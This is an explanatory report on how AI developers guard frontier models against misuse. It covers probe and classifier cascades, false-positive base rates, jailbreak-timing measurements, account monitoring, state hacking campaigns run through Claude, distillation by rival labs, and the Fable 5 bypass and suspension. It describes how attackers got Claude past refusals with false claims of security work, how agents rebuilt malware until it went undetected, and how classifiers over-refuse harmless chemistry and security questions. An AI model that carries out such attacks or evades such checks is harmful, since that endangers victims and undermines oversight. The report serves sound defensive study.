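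A probe that works while the model is still writing is hard to train, because a harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same sentence, but the training data label only the complete exchange. Ordinary training would therefore push the probe towards a 50% estimate on an innocent opening. Cunningham and colleagues give each position a weight that grows exponentially with the probe's score there, so the opening counts for little and a confident false alarm is heavily penalised. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger the alarm. On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red teaming, the best probe let through around 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a much larger classifier, though it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Nobody had adapted those attacks to the probe.

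Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They found that simple probes often fail on very long inputs. Suppose the probe's score, z, averages +5 over 200 harmful tokens and −1 over the other 99,800 tokens of a large program. The average over the whole input is −0.99, so the input looks harmless. The design Google chose takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which in this example would be about +5. The table compares this design with a simple averaging probe and with Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

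| Test | Simple probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary long inputs wrongly flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Plain short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
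| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Looking for the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a long text has more chances to produce a misleadingly high one. One design that used the highest score of any single token wrongly flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. Another option for Google was to train probes directly on long inputs, which worked well but made training 22 times as expensive.

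The chosen probe did better than Flash on long inputs and known jailbreaks but missed twice as many of the attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories as Flash did. Google therefore tested a cascade that uses the probe's verdict when its score is very high or very low and sends the rest to Flash. The cascade sent about 8% of requests to Flash and had a lower weighted error rate than either classifier alone. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash and much cheaper.

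Google has since deployed probes in user-facing Gemini products. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Ten harmful requests in a million

When harmful requests are rare, most blocks are mistakes, just as most alarms were false for the prompt injection detectors described earlier. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful and the classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%. It will block 1% of the other 999,990 requests, or about 10,000 harmless ones. If it also catches 95% of the harmful requests, fewer than one block in a thousand will be correct. In general:

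share of blocks that are correct = h × t ÷ (h × t + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of requests that are harmful, t is the share of those that the classifier catches, and f is the false-positive rate. The next table keeps h at 10 in a million and t at 95%.

| False-positive rate | Harmless requests blocked per million | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 0.25% |
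| 0.05% | 500 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% |

The true share of harmful requests is unknown and probably differs a lot between subjects. But if these numbers are roughly right, a single block isn't good evidence that the user meant harm. Even at the 0.05% that Anthropic reached, about 98 of every 100 blocked requests would be innocent.

Developers must decide how many harmless requests they will block to stop one attack. When Google chose its thresholds, it gave the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. Because attacks are so rare, a single missed attack still counts for far more than a single blocked harmless request. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, one missed attack counts as much as roughly 10,000 blocked harmless requests.

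The mistakes also mostly affect people who ask about particular subjects. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers added more refusals for questions about chemistry than for traffic in general, and Flash flagged 14% of harmless security questions in Google's test. A biology student or network engineer may therefore get refusals that most customers never see. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that subjects with few innocent uses may be easier to defend for this reason. A developer can widen the safety margin around a dangerous subject by also blocking borderline requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026, but the same specialists will get most of the extra refusals.

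### Whether two checks miss the same attacks

Adding a check can reduce misses or false positives, depending on how the developer combines the results. Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if either check flags the request | 0.25% | 1.99% |
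| Block only if both flag it | 9.75% | 0.01% |

A simple cascade follows the rule in the bottom row because an attack that the first check misses never reaches the second, which uses more compute. This is why Anthropic set its small classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though it then raises many false alarms. If the first check misses only 1% of attacks, the cascade misses 5.95%, not much more than the second check would miss alone.

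The 0.25% in the top row (5% of 5%) is correct only if the two checks' errors are independent. Of 1,000 attacks, check A misses 50. If an unusual disguise got those 50 past A and also fools B, all of them may get through, which is 5% instead of 0.25%. The combined miss rate is therefore A's miss rate multiplied by B's miss rate on the attacks that A missed.

Sharma and colleagues found that, on a sample of prompts from the first bounty programme, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against refusal training alone, 2% once Anthropic added the input classifier, and 0.5% with the output classifier as well. The input classifier let through about a seventh of the attacks that had beaten refusal training, and the output classifier let through a quarter of those. Multiplying 14% by these two fractions gives 0.5% because each fraction covers only attacks that had passed the earlier safeguards. The output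 classifier might have let through a very different fraction of attacks that the earlier safeguards had not filtered.

Cunningham and colleagues looked for checks that fail on different attacks. Two classifiers that read the same text tended to rank attacks similarly, while the probe's rankings were less similar to a classifier's. Averaging the scores of the probe and one classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of two classifiers, and used less compute. In the final system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to the classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted sum of both scores, with 55% for the probe and 45% for the classifier. An attacker has to keep this sum low, which is harder if a disguise that fools the classifier still leaves signs of harm in the activations. Anthropic says that internal activity is much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. That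 is plausible, but few people outside the company have been able to attack this kind of probe directly.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute has measured progress by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, because a publicly known attack still worked. They needed more than 7 hours for the later one, about 40 times as long, and had to develop a new attack.

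In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), head of the institute's red team, credits such gains to targeted investment by developers, including separate classifiers and additional safety training. The comparison can't show how much the classifiers contributed, because the systems also differed in other ways. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, and Davies calls the time taken a "pretty rough metric".

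Protection varied even within one product. Davies describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Developers had built their extra classifiers for a few dangers, so attackers with other aims often faced little more than refusal training. Jailbreaking times for recent models also varied between developers, from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Open-weight models were much easier to break.

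The institute's run of breaking every system it tested continued in 2026. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that the institute's red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model after about six hours. Comparing this with the 7 hours doesn't show whether defences have stalled, because hacking has many more innocent uses than biological weapons and is harder to filter.

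Classifiers raised F, the cost of finding a bypass in the earlier inequality. At $200 an hour for an expert's time, F rose from about $33 to $1,400. In the earlier hypothetical example, the owner of a reusable jailbreak made $19 per use after paying for queries, so recovering the increase would take about 72 more uses. A reseller with hundreds of customers could afford that. Classifiers probably do more to stop people who lack the skill to find a bypass, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own experts.

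### Watching accounts as well as requests

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search could find universal jailbreaks against the strongest deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can solve this problem. A safeguard that evaluates each exchange separately treats an attacker's hundred-thousandth attempt the same as the first, so the institute recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests.

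Account-level monitoring can detect attacks from patterns of blocks that mean little individually. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of requests at random, a customer who sends 1,000 requests a month will see about one block every two months. Ten blocks in one month would almost never happen by chance, even among millions of customers. An automated search that needs hundreds of thousands of queries may trigger thousands of blocks, so it should be easy to notice.

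In practice, however, false positives affect some users more than others. A toxicologist whose questions trigger the classifier 5% of the time would be blocked about ten times in 200 questions. If the provider automatically closes accounts after ten blocks, it will lose some of the users with the best reasons to ask. It can avoid this by having staff review accounts before closing them, or by letting specialists verify their identity in advance. Both take staff time, and a review may come too late to stop an attacker who needs only one answer.

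Attackers can respond by spreading their attempts across many accounts. If a provider closes each account after 100 blocks, a search that triggers 300,000 blocks will use up 3,000 accounts. Poison Claude, the reseller described earlier, shows that criminals can gather accounts in bulk. The provider then has to look across accounts for similar requests or shared payment details.

The institute ran its search on accounts that were exempt from bans. It says repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The result is strong evidence that an attacker can defeat the classifiers when no other safeguard interferes, but it doesn't show that the same search would succeed against the complete service. It also doesn't show that bans would have stopped the search, because the institute did not test an attacker who kept switching accounts. After its public contest a year earlier,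 Anthropic had also noted that on a live service it could investigate users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

Before publishing, the institute shared its findings with both companies, and each developed measures against this kind of search. The institute also withheld some details and released no code. Even with its help, a researcher at a leading AI company took several weeks to reproduce the work.

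## Why states and rival developers targeted frontier models, 2025–2026

Bypassing an early chatbot's safeguards mostly gave an attacker information, which a determined person could often find elsewhere. Once models could run software and work for hours with little supervision, an attacker who bypassed the safeguards could also use the model to carry out work. Astra, as described earlier, completed 92% of OpenAI's exploit-writing tasks under the terms given to vetted defenders. Few people can do such work, and an attacker who got past the safeguards could run many copies of the model at once. Customers can't download Astra, so the attacker would have to do this through a hosted service.

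Intelligence services can use a frontier model's work for spying, and rival developers can train competing models on its answers. Unlike the criminals described earlier, neither needs to profit from each use, so both can justify attacks that would lose a criminal money.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, the same programming tool the extortionist had used. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

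The operators chose the targets and built a program that handed the work to Claude in pieces. Claude looked for weak points in each network, wrote and tested code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it copied. People approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting to attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes; in another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database and a person spent five to twenty minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

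The operators got past refusal training by falsely claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, much as the extortionist had. Each task also looked like routine technical work, so a safeguard that assessed it in isolation had little basis for blocking it.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its scale. At the campaign's peak, Claude was handling several operations per second, more than any person could have typed. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them, warning affected organisations and working with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Banning accounts could not remove the intruders from victims' networks, and Anthropic found signs that the group had already given other teams access to some of those networks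 for longer-term spying.

Some security researchers outside Anthropic doubted its account when it appeared, questioning the 80% to 90% figure and complaining that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check their networks for the same intruder. Even if accurate, the figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which may not capture the work of building the system that directed Claude. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery, so people had to check its results. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so the new element was the automation.

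The 2025 report doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the Chinese state as the sponsor. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic described the operation more cautiously, as "suspected state-sponsored". The later report also addressed the complaint about missing indicators, at least for its own cases. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, writes that it includes indicators for several campaigns and that security experts largely applauded it, although it gives no overall figures for the misuse Anthropic detects.

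### Russian and Chinese operations in 2026

The same report has better evidence for a Russian case. Anthropic describes a group, GTG-20006, whose methods match public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western intelligence agencies link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. GTG-20006 targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days taking apart stolen software for a drone's vision system. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used their systems to direct guests to malware.

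Microsoft, which had investigated the hotel attacks separately, also connected them to Midnight Blizzard and said AI had helped with a significant part of the group's work, according to The Insider's *Russia-linked hackers used Claude agents to target Ukraine*. However, only Anthropic's records show what Claude did.

GTG-20006 used Claude partly to keep its malware hidden. Security products recognise malware by features of known samples, so an attacker whose program is detected normally has to spend time building a replacement. When a product detected one of the group's programs, AI agents altered and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. Anthropic argues that this could, "at least in theory", shift the burden back to defenders.

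A small group with little experience can work this way. Anthropic traced another operation, GTG-10007, to Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. They targeted about fifty organisations and ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. One of these automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-day flaws in a month. The operators confirmed some flaws in their own laboratory, but Anthropic describes the monthly total only as possible flaws. It is unclear whom the group worked for. They automated the collection of foreign military documents, which fits the interests of Chinese intelligence, but focused their hands-on break-ins on victims inside China. The two students may be an example of what Anthropic concluded from its study of 832 banned accounts, that the most dangerous users now stand out by how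 they organise AI agents rather than by technical skill.

### Copying a model through its answers

Developers often distill their own models to make cheaper versions for customers, but most forbid competitors to distill them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February 2026 that Chinese companies were using unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions.

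Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three wanted Claude's strongest skills, such as coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which provided scores for reinforcement learning, and to reword politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

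The alleged volumes soon grew. In June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September Anthropic was alleging more than 151 million exchanges for May to July. Alibaba may have sent much more traffic over the summer, or Anthropic may have traced more of the existing traffic to it. The table gives the September figures for five companies and the daily averages calculated from them.

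| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

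DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it sent requests more than three times as fast.

Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their models had written them. This would have given both companies realistic questions and good answers to train on. It also exposed the customers' secrets to an American company. One request that DeepSeek passed on contained working login details for a Russian government database.

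The White House took up the accusations in an April memo that blamed mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, CISA and FBI named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies said the activity had begun by late 2024 and judged that the Chinese government probably knew of it. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

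### Answers from China, and the evidence

The accused companies said little in public. DeepSeek had not commented on OpenAI's allegations when *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reported on them in February. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times by the time the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Moonshot declined to comment on the agencies' advisory, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*.

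China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a normal practice American companies also use. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* adds that the advisory offered no evidence.

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Many people also accuse American developers of training on others' work without permission. These points bear on whether distillation is wrong, but they don't rebut the specific claims about false identities and stolen payment cards.

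Lawfare notes that several American developers have reported such campaigns, including Google, which described one of 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. Each company can count the exchanges in its own records, so the reported volumes are probably more reliable than the claims about who was responsible. To identify the three developers it accused in February, Anthropic used internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from partners who had seen the same activity. Some request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That would be strong evidence if outsiders could inspect it, but Anthropic has published its conclusions without the records.

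The American accounts don't entirely agree. According to Engadget, the agencies say that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, to train Kimi K3. Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, and it attributed the attempt on Fable it described to Zhipu.

It is harder to establish how much the copying helped than whether it happened. Anthropic claims that these Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but nobody can test this without knowing what went into their models' training. Anthropic uses the claim to defend export controls on advanced chips, a policy it has long supported.

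### Why copying costs less than research

A developer can teach its model to solve difficult programming problems by letting it try repeatedly and training it on the solutions that work. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each try, it needs 1/p tries on average to produce one correct solution. At p = 0.1%, the developer pays for 1,000 tries on average. A frontier model that solves the same problem half the time needs two tries on average, and its worked answer shows the steps as well as the result. A rival that trains on these answers also avoids paying for research that led nowhere, because it sees only what the successful model can do.

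The copying may be cheap. If an exchange cost 5 cents on average, a figure chosen only for illustration, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.6 million at official prices, or $380,000 to $1.1 million at the 5% to 15% of those prices that the reseller Poison Claude charged. Long sessions of agent work would cost more.

These savings can distort comparisons between developers. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' objection that this figure omits the true cost of data obtained through distillation. A developer that distills another model still needs a capable model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it, and copied answers can't directly teach its model to solve problems the original can't solve.

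A model trained on another model's outputs may lack the original's safeguards, because this training doesn't reproduce the classifiers, identity checks and account-level monitoring around the original. The copy could learn some of the original's refusals if the collected exchanges included them, but someone collecting good solutions to programming problems has little reason to ask for harmful material or to keep a refusal. Whoever trains the copy can add their own safeguards.

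Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help the copy gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges used to train it contain little about either subject. This is plausible, because better reasoning helps with most tasks. Blocking dangerous questions therefore won't reliably keep dangerous abilities out of a copy.

### States, rivals and criminals compared

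The cases suggest some broad differences between the three kinds of attacker.

| | Intelligence services | Rival developers | Criminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Large, with no need for a financial return | Large, but copying must cost less than research | Limited by what the crime is likely to earn |
| Patience | Months or years for an important target | Until a newer model makes the data less useful | Usually short, because costs mount until someone pays |
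| Fear of exposure | Losing the operation and its sources | Bans, sanctions and loss of customers' trust | Arrest and seizure of money |
| Need for secrecy | High during the theft and often for years afterwards | High while collecting answers, lower once training ends | High until the victim pays, and lasting for the criminal's identity |

Criminals can least afford extra costs, so expensive accounts and early bans hurt them most. They also can't count on a government to protect them from prosecution.

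An intelligence service can easily spare the seven hours of expert work that the UK AI Security Institute needed to break a well-defended system, so a better classifier may delay it but probably won't deter it. The provider's records are a bigger problem for spies, because anyone who uses a hosted American model leaves an American company with evidence of their targets and methods. Anthropic learned enough about GTG-20006 to publish the names of its malicious programs and the nickname of one of its operators. A state therefore has more to fear from monitoring than from refusals, provided that somebody examines the records before the theft is over. Reserving the strongest cyber abilities for vetted customers leaves fewer accounts to watch, though a state might take one over. A state can also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which leaves the developer no record but may mean settling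 for a less capable model.

Rival developers have less to fear from being named if their government defends them. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry China's AI laboratories. Filters for harmful content seldom affect rival developers either, but they did affect Zhipu when it sought hacking skills from Fable. Anthropic says that Fable's cyber safeguards thwarted the attempt, and that Zhipu's staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

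A rival developer's main weakness is the number of requests it needs, but it can hide that number by spreading them across many accounts. The next table shows the traffic per account in four campaigns reported by Anthropic, assuming that each company divided its traffic equally among its accounts.

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, on its busiest days | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day | About 860 |
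| Zhipu, copying Claude's reasoning | 273 | 770,609 in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, passing on customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

A limit on each account's use could have slowed Alibaba, but Moonshot's accounts were no busier than an ordinary customer's. Providers have to look for links between accounts to find those. The US agencies also advise looking for accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limits. Banning accounts in batches may achieve little. When Anthropic closed one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all at once.

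Developers can also make each answer less useful for training. Claude now gives users a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which still lets them follow the answer but gives a copier less to imitate. The agencies also suggest that providers vary their responses to suspected distillers or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This could harm innocent customers, such as a university whose large automated test looks much like distillation. If the provider secretly gave it worse answers, its researchers might publish wrong results, whereas they could at least complain about an open refusal.

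These measures cannot recover answers that someone has already saved. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from services that pass users' requests to the model. The users may have been ordinary people who didn't know that anyone would sell the answers, in which case Anthropic would have seen no sign of distillation in their requests.

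## How a reported bypass took Claude Fable 5 offline, June–November 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government heard that Amazon researchers had got past some of its safeguards. The model returned on 1 July. No government had previously caused the suspension of general access to an AI model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Developers and officials had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak, so it was hard to settle whether the bypass justified the suspension. Over the next five months, developers proposed two methods for rating jailbreaks.

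### One model, two levels of access

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to the public and gave Mythos, which has fewer restrictions, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Reserving the riskiest capabilities for vetted users is called tiered access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

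Anthropic sorts security work on Fable into four categories. It prohibits ransomware, other malware and sabotage of infrastructure such as power or water systems, because these help attackers far more than defenders. "High-risk dual use" covers work that security professionals do every day and criminals also do, such as breaking into a network or writing an exploit. Only the user's identity and authorisation distinguish legitimate work from criminal work, so Anthropic intends to block this category on Fable until it can better recognise legitimate users. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding flaws that other available models can also find, and Anthropic allows some of it. The fourth category is benign work such as debugging, which Anthropic intends to allow.

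OpenAI later restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities by account. Ordinary customers and vetted defenders use the same model, but only those approved through the Daybreak programme get wider permissions.

Tiered access depends on careful vetting. The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust* reports that, some weeks before Fable's release, officials approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had it. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly ended its access. Two White House officials said that Anthropic had taken days to name the additional recipients, and that the administration had begun to consider export controls. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the Korean company's name and said the threat of export controls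 came only after Amazon's warning.

### From a warning to an export control

On Thursday 11 June, two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about his researchers' findings. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the whole crackdown to a phone call from Jassy, but at least five other companies also contacted the administration that day or the next, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant*.

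Amazon has said little about its part. A spokesperson, quoted in Financial Express's *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*, said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. A source told Politico that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, Jassy was responding to that request and had not set out to report a company in which Amazon invests.

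Officials spent much of Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, joined three calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He argued that they had mistaken a narrow bypass for something much broader.

The White House and Anthropic describe that day differently. A White House official quoted in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI* called the controls a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side says it was suddenly given 90 minutes to remove the model. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing Politico, reports that officials also claimed they couldn't reach Amodei at first because he was at a wellness retreat, which the company called "absolutely false". A person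 close to Anthropic said the first contact came around noon. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., so by that account the direct talks lasted about five hours at most, and the hours of pleading and the 90-minute deadline could both be true.

The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable or Mythos inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. The department had not ordered a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI companies to consider whether they need real-time nationality checks.

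The order puzzled some supporters of export controls. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that it was "not well thought-out", because it stopped even Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing their research (The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*).

The administration gave few reasons. Anthropic said the same day that the letter did not specify the security concern and that officials had described the bypass only verbally (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). That accusation and the earlier quarrel over who had Mythos suggest that officials were judging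 the company's conduct as well as the bypass.

Semafor also reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same bypass. Anthropic replied that nobody from the White House had raised this with the company, and that it blocks access from China. The block doesn't rule out such use, since Chinese developers had allegedly reached Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts. But Financial Express notes that it was unclear what evidence the officials had, so their suspicion is not strong evidence either.

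On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations, and Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the talks. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Within 24 hours of the original order, Zhipu, a Chinese competitor, had announced an open-weight model with no regional restrictions and presented the ban as proof that foreign customers couldn't rely on American models. AI Central reports that Zhipu's shares closed up 33% the following Monday.

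### How serious the bypass was

On 12 June Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. In a post on 30 June, it added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic still called this routine defensive work. But in July it classed exploit writing as high-risk dual use, so at least one output was of a kind that Fable's classifiers are supposed to stop.

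Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If this is right, the order kept very little from foreign attackers, who could have used one of the other models.

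Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. It says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, but does not say that either repeated the tests on weaker models. It also reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, examined Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgment is about how hard Fable is to bypass, not how useful this particular bypass was. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so praising the original safeguards was awkward for it, though the praise is reported by Anthropic.

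Some evidence on breadth comes from outside testers, but it too is reported by Anthropic. The company says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, which criticizes how the industry handles jailbreaks, refers to the Amazon finding only as an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak".

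A narrow bypass could still be dangerous if it worked on hard problems. Other models matched Fable on the flaws described in Amazon's report, which shows that those flaws were easy to find, but not what the technique would have produced on code whose flaws only Mythos can find. Testing that would mean running the technique on such code and comparing Fable's answers with those of Mythos. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't describe a test of this kind.

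Everyone involved had something at stake. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public and had just lost its flagship product. Amazon had invested more than $8 billion in Anthropic and hosted its models, but also sold competing ones, so the suspension could both hurt and help it. The administration had to defend an unprecedented order against a company it already distrusted. Some of the coverage also had ties to Amazon. Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns The Washington Post, which the Spokesman-Review article names in a disclosure, and DeepLearning.AI's founder, Andrew Ng, sits on Amazon's board.

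Anthropic's limited comparison is credible because the company named eight models, and Amazon and the government had the evidence to expose a false claim. The case for the order would have to depend on something else, such as harder targets, the suspected Chinese use or a general loss of trust. Officials published no evidence on the first two.

### The safety margin

Anthropic also argued that the bypass had worked only on requests the company blocks as a precaution. Fable's classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look very clearly safe. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable than for any earlier model.

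Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100, and an attacker can disguise any request so that its score drops by 25 points. The developer can block everything that scores above 60, or widen the margin by blocking everything above 30.

| Request | Score | Blocking above 60 | Blocking above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search a program for common flaws | 45 | Allowed | Blocked |
| The same search, disguised | 20 | Allowed | Allowed |
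| Build a chain of exploits | 80 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The same chain, disguised | 55 | Allowed | Blocked |

With the wider margin, the disguise still works, but it only gets the attacker a search that a developer with the narrower margin would have allowed. The dangerous request remains blocked. Anthropic calls this a "minor" jailbreak, and it places the Amazon finding in the second row.

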